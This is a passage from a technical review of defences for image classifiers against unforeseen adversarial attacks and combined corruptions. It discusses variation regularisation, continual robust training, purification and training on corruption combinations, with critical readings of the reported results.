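where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ limit how fast the loss and the remaining layers can respond to a change in their inputs.

A defender who does not know $T$ cannot calculate $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that, for every network under consideration, the variation under the training attack limits $V(h,T)$ through an expansion function $s$, with $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$. The function must be zero at zero and rise steadily, so that reducing the known variation also reduces the limit on the unknown one.

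The method depends on whether such an expansion function exists. It generally does not if the defender trains only on unchanged pictures, because the known variation is then zero for every network, including very fragile ones. Dai and colleagues prove that it exists for ℓp attacks on a class of linear models. They also measured 315 saved copies of neural networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope covered them all. However, they compared only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so the function's existence remains an assumption for an attack that nobody has described.

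Variation regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, equal to the variation under the training attack multiplied by a chosen weight. The table shows the results without and with this penalty. The worst case covers stronger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks as well as spatial and recolouring ones.

| Data and training attack | Clean, without → with | Worst case, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.5% → 85.2% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
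| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 25.7% → 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 60.9% → 51.5% | 0.4% → 3.1% |

ImageNette is a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The penalty improved the worst case in every row, but on CIFAR-10 nearly nine in ten pictures still failed under at least one attack. The largest gain was against spatial attacks, where accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4% after training on ℓ2 attacks alone. The experiments with the expansion function do not explain this result, because they included no spatial attacks.

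Adding the penalty to perceptual training also raised accuracy against the thorough LPIPS-limited attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Worst-case accuracy over four other attacks rose by only one point, to 28.8%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose and may poorly predict the loss under a new attack.

### Attacks that arrive one after another

The methods so far fix the network before the unknown attack arrives. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, let the defender learn about attacks one at a time and update the network after each. If $K(t)$ is the set of attacks known at time $t$, the loss of a network $h$ at that time is

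$$\mathcal{L}(h,t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)}\ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $P$ is an attack that changes the picture $x$ to make $h$ err, and the maximum selects the most harmful known attack for each picture. The loss may be as high as $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ for a period $\Delta t$ after a new attack appears, but after that it must not exceed a stricter tolerance, $\delta_{\text{known}}$. The defender needs some protection from the first day, good protection once the period ends, and a quick way to improve from one to the other. Retraining the network from scratch on every known attack after each discovery would take too long if the period is short.

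Their theorem compares the losses under two attacks, with no requirement that either contains the other. The network's output $h(x)$ is now its logits, the raw scores it gives each class before turning them into probabilities. Call the attack with the higher loss attack 1 and the other attack 2, and let $C_j(x)$ be the versions of a picture that attack $j$ can produce. The greatest distance that attack $j$ can move the logits is

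$$r_j(x)=\max_{z\in C_j(x)}\|h(z)-h(x)\|_2.$$

With probability at least $1-\rho$ over a random sample of $n$ pictures,

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D.$$

The loss can change by at most $M_1$ per unit of distance in the logits. The last term, $D=M_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$, accounts for sampling error, where $M_2$ is the largest possible loss.

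The proof has three steps:

- A standard inequality for averages (Hoeffding's) shows that the gap between the two losses on the sample is probably close to the true gap.
- For each picture, the two losses can differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between the logits of the two attacked versions.
- That distance is no longer than the route through the original picture, from one attacked version back to the original and out to the other. Each part of the route is at most the greatest distance that attack can move the logits.

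The first step of the proof contains a small error. The difference between two losses can lie anywhere from $-M_2$ to $M_2$, twice the range the proof assumes, so $D$ should be twice as large. The result also applies only to a network fixed before the pictures were drawn, so a defender calculating the bound needs pictures that were not in the training set.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a bus logits of 3.00 for "bus" and 1.00 for "lorry". A pixel attack changes them to 2.84 and 1.12 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The logits have moved a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{0.16^2+0.12^2}=0.2$.

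The theorem requires a loss that has a maximum and changes gradually. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no maximum, and a count of errors jumps when the correct class gains or loses the highest score. One suitable loss is 1 if the correct class does not have the highest score, 0 if it leads by three points or more, and falls linearly in between. Its maximum is 1, and it changes by less than 0.5 per unit of distance, so $M_2=1$ and $M_1=0.5$ can be used. With 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the corrected $D$ is 0.03.

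Here are three invented networks, with the average greatest distance that each attack can move their logits:

| Network | Pixel attack | Spatial attack | Bound on the gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.03 = 2.28 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.03 = 1.63 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.03 = 0.28 |

If network C's loss under the pixel attack is 0.30, the bound limits its loss under the spatial attack to 0.58, so the network must still label at least 42% of spatially attacked pictures correctly. The bound is useless for networks A and B, because the loss runs from 0 to 1 and no gap can be larger than 1 anyway.

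A defender who knows only the pixel attack can reduce the first distance from 1.5 to 0.2, which turns network A into network B. The theorem does not guarantee that the second distance also falls, so this has to be tested by experiment, as with the expansion function. The bound is also loose when the attacks are similar. Two identical attacks have a gap of zero, but the theorem still adds their distances.

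The penalty that follows from the theorem is the average greatest distance under a known attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\mathcal{L}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r(x_i).$$

Here $m$ is the number of training pictures, $r(x_i)$ is the greatest distance for picture $x_i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is closely related to variation regularisation, which measures the distance between two altered versions rather than between an altered version and the original. For the same network and attack, the variation penalty is always between one and two times as large as this one.

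### How much of the old defence survives

Dai and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, introduced in the order ℓ2, spatial, ℓ∞ and recolouring. They trained a network for 100 epochs on the first attack and fine-tuned it for 10 after each new one. Fine-tuning can use only the new attack, or it can use replay, which draws one known attack for each batch and favours those that cause the most errors.

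Without the penalty or replay, earlier defences weaken quickly. Fine-tuning on spatial attacks reduced accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. Accuracy against spatial attacks was then 54.5%, but it fell to 11.2% after fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks and to 3.9% after recolouring attacks. With the penalty, accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%, and accuracy against spatial attacks fell from 61.5% to 47.3% and then 25.8%. Final accuracy against spatial attacks was higher with replay alone, at 44.8%, and higher still with both replay and the penalty, at 58.5%.

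The next table gives worst-case accuracy over all four attacks at every stage, including those that had not yet arrived.

| Latest attack in training | New attack only | New attack only, with penalty | Replay | Replay, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.2% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 31.3% |
| Spatial | 5.9% | 21.1% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| ℓ∞ | 7.7% | 36.6% | 28.6% | 35.5% |
| Recolouring | 2.5% | 19.2% | 29.4% | 34.9% |

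The bottom right-hand figure is the paper's main result, a gain of 5.48 points over replay without the penalty. The first row is more striking because, after training on ℓ2 attacks alone, the network with the penalty already had a worst-case accuracy of 31.3%, higher than the network without it reached after three rounds of replay. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points, from 91.2% to 89.4%.

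Updating for one attack can also weaken the defence against the next. With replay and the penalty, fine-tuning on spatial attacks reduced accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, which had not yet arrived, from 34.0% to 15.4%, and halved the worst-case figure. If each error counts as a loss of 1, this network meets the definition only if $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ is about 0.85 when the ℓ∞ attack appears and $\delta_{\text{known}}$ is at least 0.65 after the last update. A defender would therefore have to accept errors on about 85% of attacked pictures during the grace period and at least 65% after it.

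The penalty adds training time. It increased the initial training from 8.7 hours to 17.2, and the last update, which also used replay, from 2.3 hours to 3.4. A more thorough form of replay, which tries every known attack on every picture and trains on the worst, reached 36.0% without the penalty, but its last update took 8.5 hours. Training from scratch on the worst of all four attacks reached 37.4% in 61 hours, compared with 27 hours for the whole sequence of updates.

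The gains on ImageNette were generally much smaller, and training from scratch remained ahead. On CIFAR-100, the penalty generally did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the dataset. Their networks reached at most 32% accuracy against spatial attacks and 25% against ℓ∞ attacks. They also fine-tuned ImageNette networks on 144 pairings of an old attack with a new one. The penalty usually raised the worst-case accuracy over the pair, by as much as 8.7 points, but lowered clean accuracy.

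A broader test on CIFAR-10 used 12 attacks, including the eight core attacks of the ImageNet-UA benchmark. After initial training on ℓ2 attacks, the penalty (at half the strength used in the sequence) raised worst-case accuracy from 0.1% to 5.9%. A version that penalises movement under random noise, with no search, reached 6.2%. After initial training on ℓ∞ attacks, the random version reached 8.4%, compared with 5.5% for the searched one, but accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 51.0% to 40.6%. Random noise tended to lower worst-case accuracy when Dai and colleagues used it in fine-tuning. Even the best network in the 12-attack test failed on more than nine pictures in ten under at least one attack.

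### Cleaning the picture first

Purification defends a classifier without retraining it. A generative model trained on ordinary pictures redraws each picture before classification. If the model removes whatever does not belong in an ordinary picture, the defence should work regardless of which attack was used.

In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) first damage the picture by adding Gaussian noise and blanking out random patches, which breaks up the attacker's pattern. A generator $g$ then restores the picture for the classifier $f$, so the whole system computes $f(g(t(x)))$, where $t$ is the random damage. They also fine-tune the generator on attacked pictures, with a loss that rises when the classifier mislabels the restored picture. The classifier stays fixed.

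On CIFAR-10, this system was 89.1% accurate on clean pictures, 71.2% under ℓ∞ attacks, 73.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 56.4% under spatial attacks. Under spatial attacks, DiffPure, an earlier purifier that uses a diffusion model, scored 55.0%, and the two versions of perceptual training scored 46.4% and 64.5%. The second version was only 71.6% accurate on clean pictures. If these figures are right, purification substantially protects against a new type of attack and keeps clean accuracy high.

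But a purifier can look like a strong defence because the attack used to test it was weak. An attacker normally follows the gradient, the direction in which each pixel should change to raise the loss. The purifier's random damage makes this direction different on every run, and calculating it through a long chain of redrawing steps takes a lot of computation. An attack adapted to the defence averages the gradient over many runs and calculates it through the whole purifier. A shortcut that takes less computation is to calculate the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

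Lin and colleagues average over the randomness in their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests and use the shortcut in some others. They don't mention doing either in the spatial test. That test follows the settings Laidlaw and colleagues used to attack classifiers without a purifier.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, give a clearer picture of how much adaptation matters. Their purifier uses a model that hides patches of a picture and predicts them from the rest. Attack noise too faint to notice makes the predictions much worse, so the purifier adjusts the pixels in small steps to reduce the prediction error, within a limit on the total change. The best version also fine-tunes the model with the classifier's loss. On CIFAR-10, with the same ℓ∞ limit each time, its accuracy depended heavily on the attack:

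| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 93.1% |
| Square, an attack with no knowledge of the defence | 93.3% |
| Shortcut gradient, averaged over 20 runs | 85.4% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with full gradients | 75.8% |
| 200 steps with exact gradients, averaged over 20 runs | 62.1% |

The attack with no knowledge of the defence did no measurable harm, while the strongest attack lowered accuracy by 31 points. DiffPure's accuracy shows a similar drop between two studies that used the same classifier design and ℓ∞ limit. Lin and colleagues report 71.3% under AutoAttack, and Dou and colleagues report 42.2% under their strongest test.

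Dou and colleagues also test "unseen threats" after fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 65.1% against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes, and 73.6% against ℓ2 attacks. Both figures are higher than the one for the ℓ∞ attacks used in fine-tuning, so the new attacks were probably easier at the strengths chosen. The test also covers only pixel attacks, not spatial or recolouring ones. The ℓ2 figure is uncertain because the paper gives 69.6%, 73.6% and 75.5% for what appears to be the same classifier and limit.

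The strongest tests of purification cover only pixel attacks, and the one spatial result comes from a test with no stated adaptation of the attack to the purifier. Until someone attacks that purifier with spatial changes and exact gradients, its 56.4% result is best treated as an upper limit.

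## Do the combinations themselves have to be in the training set?

If a classifier has learnt to cope with dark pictures and with blurred ones, it may not need training pictures that are both dark and blurred. For ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, an engineer would then need 15 sets of training pictures instead of one for each of the 210 ordered pairs, and would not have to search for the worst pairs.

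Training on blur and darkness separately could teach a network to do without fine detail and without normal brightness. It could then still recognise a bus by its outline when both are missing. But a second corruption can change what the first one looks like. For example, blur turns the sharp specks of noise into soft blotches, which don't appear in training pictures with noise alone. A network may also rely on colour when a picture is blurred and on edges when it is dark, but a dark, blurred picture takes away both.

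### Training on single corruptions only

Mason and colleagues tested this with six corruptions: a change of contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise (which overwrites random pixels), inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation, and a swirl. Their networks trained on seven versions of every picture, the clean one and one for each corruption at a fixed strength. The 160 test combinations consist of all 30 ordered pairs, 40 of the 120 ordered triples, and 30 sequences each of four, five and six corruptions. Mason and colleagues ran the test on handwritten characters in 47 classes, on CIFAR-10, and on photographs of 388 people's faces.

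After standard training on the seven versions, accuracy on single corruptions was close to that of a network trained and tested on clean pictures. On pairs it was lower but still far above chance, which is about 2% for the characters, 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.3% for the faces. The networks also did fairly well on triples. Accuracy kept falling with each added corruption, and with five or six it was rarely above chance.

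Networks therefore do apply some of what they learn from single corruptions to combinations that were not in their training set. The decline is harder to interpret, because Mason and colleagues did not train a network on the combinations for comparison. Six corruptions may leave so little of a picture that no training would help. Some of the pairs avoid this problem because both corruptions are reversible. For example, inverting the colours and turning the picture by 90 degrees removes no information, and a short program could undo both exactly. The networks still fell short of clean-picture accuracy on every pair, so the shortfall on the reversible pairs must come from the network rather than from lost information.

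The corruptions are partly artificial, since cameras do not normally invert colours or swirl a scene. Each is also applied at only one strength, so the networks could not learn from milder versions.

### Making the network respond alike to every version

A common idea for improving on this is to make a network's internal signals the same for every version of a picture. If neither blur nor noise changes the signals, perhaps the two together won't either. AugMix's consistency penalty applies a similar idea to the network's predictions, and it helped with single corruptions.

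Mason and colleagues applied the idea to the signals in the last layer before the output. Their contrastive loss for two versions $a$ and $b$ of the same photograph is

$$\ell(a,b)=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_b)/\tau)}{\sum_{c}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a,z_c)/\tau)}.$$

Here $z$ is the list of signals for a picture, and $c$ runs over the versions of all the other photographs in the batch. The function sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pictures. The loss is low when the two versions of a photograph resemble each other more than they resemble other photographs. Training adds this loss to the usual classification loss.

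It helped only a little on combinations, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10. An example from the paper suggests that this is because two corruptions together can weaken an artificial neuron's response much more than either does alone. One neuron responds most strongly to a particular category. On a scale from 0 to 1, its response to that category is 1.00 for clean pictures, 0.998 after a change of contrast and 0.955 after blur, but 0.638 after both.

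On the handwritten characters, Mason and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between how similar a network's signals were across single corruptions and how accurately it classified combinations. Accuracy was higher when the signals for a combination resembled those for one of its parts, but similar signals across single corruptions did not reliably produce that resemblance. CIFAR-10 was a partial exception, because similarity across single corruptions did correlate with accuracy on combinations after standard training.

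The experiment is a weak test of the idea, though, because the contrastive loss made the signals for the characters only slightly more alike than standard training had. Mason and colleagues chose the loss's weight based on accuracy on the training corruptions, which may have favoured a low weight.

### A separate module for each corruption

The method that did best gives each corruption its own module, a few extra layers trained to undo its effect inside the network. Mason and colleagues first train a network on clean pictures and freeze its weights. For each corruption, they train a module for five epochs at every position in the network, keep the position with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures with that corruption, and finish training the module there. A test picture with inverted colours and blur passes through both modules.

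The modular network had higher average accuracy than the other two methods on all three sets of pictures for every number of corruptions, except for pairs of corruptions on faces, where contrastive training was slightly more accurate.

That comparison is uneven, because someone has to label the corruptions in each picture for the modular network. The other networks don't get these labels, and a camera on a car wouldn't have them either. The modules also need a clean copy of every corrupted training picture.

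The results also vary a lot between runs. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment three times and chose the most instructive run for their main results. In another run, the modular network did better on CIFAR-10 pictures with five corruptions but much worse on faces. Most of the variation comes from where the modules are placed. Two positions can give nearly the same accuracy on single corruptions but very different accuracy on combinations, so an engineer who has only single corruptions cannot tell which is better.

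Mason and colleagues also tried repairing the picture before classifying it. They trained one network per corruption to restore the clean picture, and ran the relevant networks in sequence. This did fairly badly on pictures with two or three corruptions, largely because the order of the repairs matters, but it often beat every other method on pictures with more. So heavily corrupted pictures must still contain some information that the other networks don't use.

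### Building the worst combination

Hsiung and colleagues put the combinations into the training set. By their account, Mao and colleagues (2021) had already used a genetic algorithm to find combinations of attacks that were stronger than any single attack, but the algorithm could search only within one family of attacks at a time, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

Hsiung and colleagues use six components. Five change the colours or the angle:

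- Hue can shift by any amount.
- Saturation and contrast can each be multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3.
- Brightness can move by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Rotation can be up to 10 degrees either way.

The sixth is an ℓ∞ attack with the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and half that on ImageNet.

Each of the first five components has a single number for its strength, $\delta$. The attack adjusts this number in the same way that an ordinary attack adjusts a pixel:

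$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}\Big)\Big).$$

The derivative indicates whether a larger or a smaller $\delta$ would raise the classifier's loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and clip keeps $\delta$ inside the allowed range. During training, the search takes seven steps per component, and a step in brightness is about 0.07. Suppose the brightness change starts at +0.05 and darkening raises the loss. The first three steps take it to −0.02, −0.09 and −0.16, and the fourth is clipped at the limit of −0.2.

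The search tunes one component, applies it, and then tunes the next on the altered picture. Tuning all the strengths together made a weaker attack. With all six components, joint tuning fooled an ℓ∞-trained network on 72.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the network had labelled correctly, compared with 95.8% for tuning one at a time. Hsiung and colleagues think the joint search is harder because it has more variables. An ideal joint search would do at least as well as tuning one at a time, so the true worst case could be higher than 95.8%.

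### Why the order matters

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.80 and 0.90, perhaps where pale lettering meets the white side of a bus. One component brightens the picture by adding 0.2 to every value, and another lowers its contrast by multiplying every value by 0.7. No value can exceed 1.

| Order | Start | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, then contrast | 0.80, 0.90 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.70, 0.70 |
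| Contrast, then brightness | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.83 |

Brightening first pushes both pixels to the maximum, which erases the edge between them, and the contrast change cannot bring it back. Changing the contrast first leaves a difference of 0.07 between the pixels, so the edge survives. An attacker who wants to hide the lettering would therefore brighten first, although both orders use the same changes at the same strengths.

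Order also matters when one component is a pixel attack. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues changed the contrast of pictures and then applied an ℓ∞ attack, which fooled an ℓ∞-trained network on 58.2% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. With the ℓ∞ attack first, the figure was 48.8%. Putting the ℓ∞ attack last also worked better with the other four components, by three to eight percentage points. A rotation or colour change can disturb a pixel pattern designed for the picture before that change, and applying the pixel attack last avoids this.

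### Learning the order

Six components have 720 possible orders, too many to try each time. An order is also all or nothing, since a component either comes first or does not, so there is no gradient to follow. Hsiung and colleagues get round this with a table of weights, $Z$, that has a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each component. Every row and every column adds up to 1. The attack applies a weighted blend of all the components at each position $i$:

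$$x^{i}=\sum_{j}z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j).$$

Here $A_j$ is component $j$, and $x^0$ is the original picture. The blended picture changes smoothly with the weights, so the algorithm can calculate how the loss responds to each weight and update the table:

$$Z\leftarrow\mathcal{S}\Big(\exp\Big(Z+\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\Big)\Big).$$

The exponential makes every entry positive. The function $\mathcal{S}$, called Sinkhorn normalisation, divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats until every row and every column adds up to 1, or very nearly.

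With brightness and contrast as the only components, all four weights might start at 0.5. Suppose the derivative of the loss is 0.4 for "brightness first", 0.2 for "contrast second", and zero for the other two weights. Adding these and taking exponentials gives 2.46 and 1.65 in the first row and 1.65 and 2.01 in the second. Normalisation turns these into:

| Position | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
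| First | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.43 | 0.57 |

An assignment algorithm then turns the weights into a definite order, here brightness before contrast. The attack starts again from the original picture and applies the components in that order, without blending.

As in standard adversarial training, the search for a damaging combination is repeated for every batch. The corruptions are applied in the same order to all images in a batch, but their strengths are set separately for each image. Hsiung and colleagues start from a network already adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, because training from scratch was unstable.

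### Results of training on combinations

These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, the attack optimises the order as well as the strengths.

| Training | Clean pictures | ℓ∞ attack alone | Five colour and rotation changes | All six components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 87.0% | 53.5% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
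| Perceptual | 82.4% | 41.2% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Combinations, random order | 82.3% | 42.7% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Combinations, optimised order | 82.1% | 46.6% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Training on combinations raised accuracy against all six components from 3.7% to 21.8%, but lowered it by about five points on clean pictures and about seven against the ℓ∞ attack alone.

ℓ∞ training made the network worse than standard training at handling the five colour and rotation changes. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of this, because it lost 66 points under the attack, while the standard network lost 51. Hsiung and colleagues found the same reversal on ImageNet (9.0% against 20.6%) and, with a related form of ℓ∞ training, on house numbers (34.7% against 68.7%). Protection against one component can evidently leave a network more exposed to combinations of others.

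Perceptual training did no better, although it is meant to protect against attacks that weren't specified in advance. Many of these pictures are probably outside its threat model, because a full shift of hue can turn a red car green, which anyone would notice.

The combined attack also fools the network on pictures that withstand each component alone. Applied one at a time, the five colour and rotation changes fooled the ℓ∞-trained network on 19.3%, 2.6%, 9.3%, 11.7% and 8.4% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. Together, these groups cover at most 51.3% of the pictures, but the combined attack fooled the network on 75.5%. So roughly a quarter of the pictures, like the school bus, withstood each individual change that the search found but not the combination. Some of them may have had single failures that the shorter searches missed, because the combined search takes more steps. For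 the network trained on combinations with optimised order, the same calculation gives only about 4%.

The ImageNet results show how the damage builds up. Each row of the table adds one component to those above it:

| Components in the attack | Standard training | Training on combinations, random order |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 48.2% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 44.5% |
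| + brightness | 25.8% | 42.2% |
| + contrast | 21.1% | 38.9% |
| + ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 11.8% |

When the attack changes only hue, the two networks are equally accurate, although the standard one is 16 points more accurate on clean pictures. The gap then widens with each colour or rotation change added. Tramèr and Boneh split one budget across components, but here every component keeps its full range, so the attacks in the lower rows also change the picture more.

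### How many combinations are enough

Optimising the order mattered much more for the attack than for the training. The six-component attack reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 3.7% with an optimised order and 10.8% with a random one. But networks trained on random orders did nearly as well as those trained on optimised ones, with 18.8% against 21.8% on all six components and 66.0% against 66.6% on the five. In a wider network, training on random orders was slightly better on the five (67.8% against 66.7%). Optimising the order raised the ResNet-50's training time from 16 hours to 28, and Hsiung and colleagues used only random order on ImageNet.

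They also tried a much simpler method, which applied random colour changes and rotations to the CIFAR-10 training pictures once, in random order, and then ran ordinary adversarial training on the results. The next table compares the wider networks:

| Training | Five colour and rotation changes | All six components |
|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| The same network, then random combinations made in advance | 47.5% | 9.8% |
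| Combinations with searched strengths, random order | 67.8% | 20.1% |

Random combinations give about two-thirds as much improvement as the search on the five changes, and slightly under half as much on all six. Some of the search's advantage may come from making new pictures throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set.

A network does not need to train on every combination. The strengths vary continuously, so it will almost never see the same combination twice, and training on a list of about 100 sequences from Volpi and Murino's evolutionary search protected a network against billions. In both studies, though, every component in the test was also in training, over the same range of strengths. The results are therefore evidence of robustness to new arrangements of known components, not to a component absent from training, such as blur or fog.

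Hsiung and colleagues also can't answer this question, because they didn't train a network on the same six components one at a time. The rise from 3.7% to 21.8% therefore combines the benefit of seeing shifted hues and rotations at all with the benefit of seeing them together. Mason and colleagues trained on single corruptions but never on combinations, so they lack the other half of the comparison.

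### Single corruptions against pairs

Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, trained on both single corruptions and pairs. They fine-tuned three pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures corrupted with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels), Gaussian noise or rotation, or with two of these. Each training set had 500 pictures, all with the same single corruption or the same pair in a fixed order. The 69 test sets included clean pictures, single corruptions and pairs, with noise at up to twice the training strength and rotations of up to 60 degrees.

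| Training pictures | Average accuracy over all 69 sets | Accuracy on the worst set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| One corruption | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Two corruptions | 87.4% | 85.4% |

The figures are averages over the three networks. Training on pairs beat training on single corruptions by 0.3 points on average and 0.6 points on the worst set. (The paper's text gives 89.57% for the worst set after training on pairs, but this repeats the figure for the best set.) The 0.6-point gain depends on AlexNet, which gained two points on its worst set. VGG-19 gained less than half a point, and ResNet-50 lost half a point.

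Dai and Berleant conclude that training on pairs makes accuracy slightly more consistent, and their figures support that. But clean training had the highest average accuracy, so the experiment is a poor guide to the value of training on any corruption. They also average over all the test sets, which hides any benefit on pairs alone.

The accuracies look suspicious. A network trained on 500 clean pictures would normally do very badly on noisy pictures turned by 60 degrees, yet the lowest figure for any network after clean training is 83%. Several of the ResNet-50 networks score almost exactly 82% on every test set. A network that picks one of ten classes at random would get 82% if the software scored each of the ten outputs separately as right or wrong, because a wrong guess still gets eight of the ten right. The paper does not describe its measure this way, but if this is how the software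 worked, some of these networks had learnt nothing, and the small differences in the table mean very little.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has added larger tests, but not the missing comparison. The training set of *SpaceDG* has nine kinds of degradation, such as haze, low light and motion blur, but only one per question. Its main benchmark also applies them one at a time, so the scores don't show how a model would handle two at once. Fine-tuning on that set raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, from 42.1% to 66.1% on degraded pictures. But its score on clean pictures rose about as much, from 49.1% to 73.2%, so most of the gain probably comes from learning to answer this kind of question about distances and directions. A single degradation still lowers the model's score by about seven points, as it did before fine-tuning.

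In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models with 26 methods and tested them on data that differed from the training data in several ways at once. Several differences together usually did more harm than one. A method that helped with one kind of difference tended to help with others, and simple hand-designed augmentation gave the best results overall. This favours random variety over lists of particular combinations. However, many of the differences were of other kinds, such as an unfamiliar picture style together with a misleading link between background and label, so the finding may not hold for blur and noise.

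Many new benchmarks still apply one corruption at a time. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, introduce Bench-C, which tests 13 models on 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 types of corruption at five severities. They kept the corruptions separate to trace changes in a model's answers to their cause, and they acknowledge that mixtures may be closer to real use. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about videos, also reports results separately for each of its 12 corruptions. Glass occlusion caused the largest drop in accuracy for all 23 models, which would be harder to detect with mixtures. Similarly, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that evaluations often use a single type of attack. Its own suite includes 21 distinct attacks but does not combine them.

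Sui and colleagues' reason for applying one corruption at a time is a good one for diagnosis. In their results, after a single corruption, 23% of the answers that were right on clean pictures became wrong, and 10% of the wrong ones became right. With two corruptions, it would be hard to tell which had caused which change. The number of possible combinations is another obstacle. But a benchmark that applies only one corruption at a time cannot show that a model recognises a school bus when the picture is dark or blurred but not when it is both.

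A fairly small experiment could settle the question for pairs. Mason and colleagues' six corruptions form 15 pairs if order is ignored. One network would train on the six single corruptions, a second on eight of the pairs, and a third on all 15, with the same number of pictures and the same range of strengths. The test would use the seven pairs left out of the second network's training, in both orders. If the first network came close to the third, combinations would not need to be in the training set. If the first fell well short but the second did not, a sample of combinations would be enough. If both fell well short, an engineer would have to train the classifier on the specific pairs it will encounter.

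## Does training on known attacks carry over to new types?

A new combination of familiar components is an easier test than a component absent from training. The clearest evidence on new components comes from studies in which researchers train a separate network against each of several attacks, then test every network against every attack. Comparing different networks under the same attack distinguishes overfitting to the training attack from a difference in difficulty between attacks.

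### Pixel attacks and spatial attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, as a baseline for perceptual adversarial training:

| Training | ℓ∞ attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 49.0% | 4.8% |
| Against spatial attacks | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Against the worst of four attacks | 25.7% | 40.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network loses 44.2 points of accuracy when the attack changes from ℓ∞ to spatial, and the spatially trained network loses 53.8 points in the reverse case. Both networks have overfit to the attacks they trained on, and differences in difficulty between the attacks explain almost none of the loss. The ℓ∞-trained network is 49.1 points less accurate than the spatially trained one under the spatial attack, and 48.9 points more accurate under the ℓ∞ attack.

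Standard networks score about zero against both attacks, so the gaps do not mean that the training made either network more vulnerable to the other attack. The gaps were also measured at only one strength of each attack, so a score near zero could mean that the network fails at the slightest distortion or only close to the limit. The two attacks also have little in common. Transfer is much better between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which are more alike, as the ImageNet results given earlier show.

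The network in the last row was trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial and recolouring attacks. It has some protection against all four, including 30.5% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, but it is 23.3 points behind the ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ∞ attacks and 13.9 points behind the spatial specialist on spatial attacks. Training on additional attacks can therefore weaken a network's defence against the original ones.

### A suite of attacks reserved for testing

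Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to measure robustness to attacks that a defence has not trained on. The original version has six attacks. Three are ℓ1 attacks and the optimised fog and snow described earlier. The other three are elastic attacks, which warp the picture smoothly; JPEG attacks, which alter the frequency values stored in a JPEG file; and Gabor attacks, which overlay striped noise.

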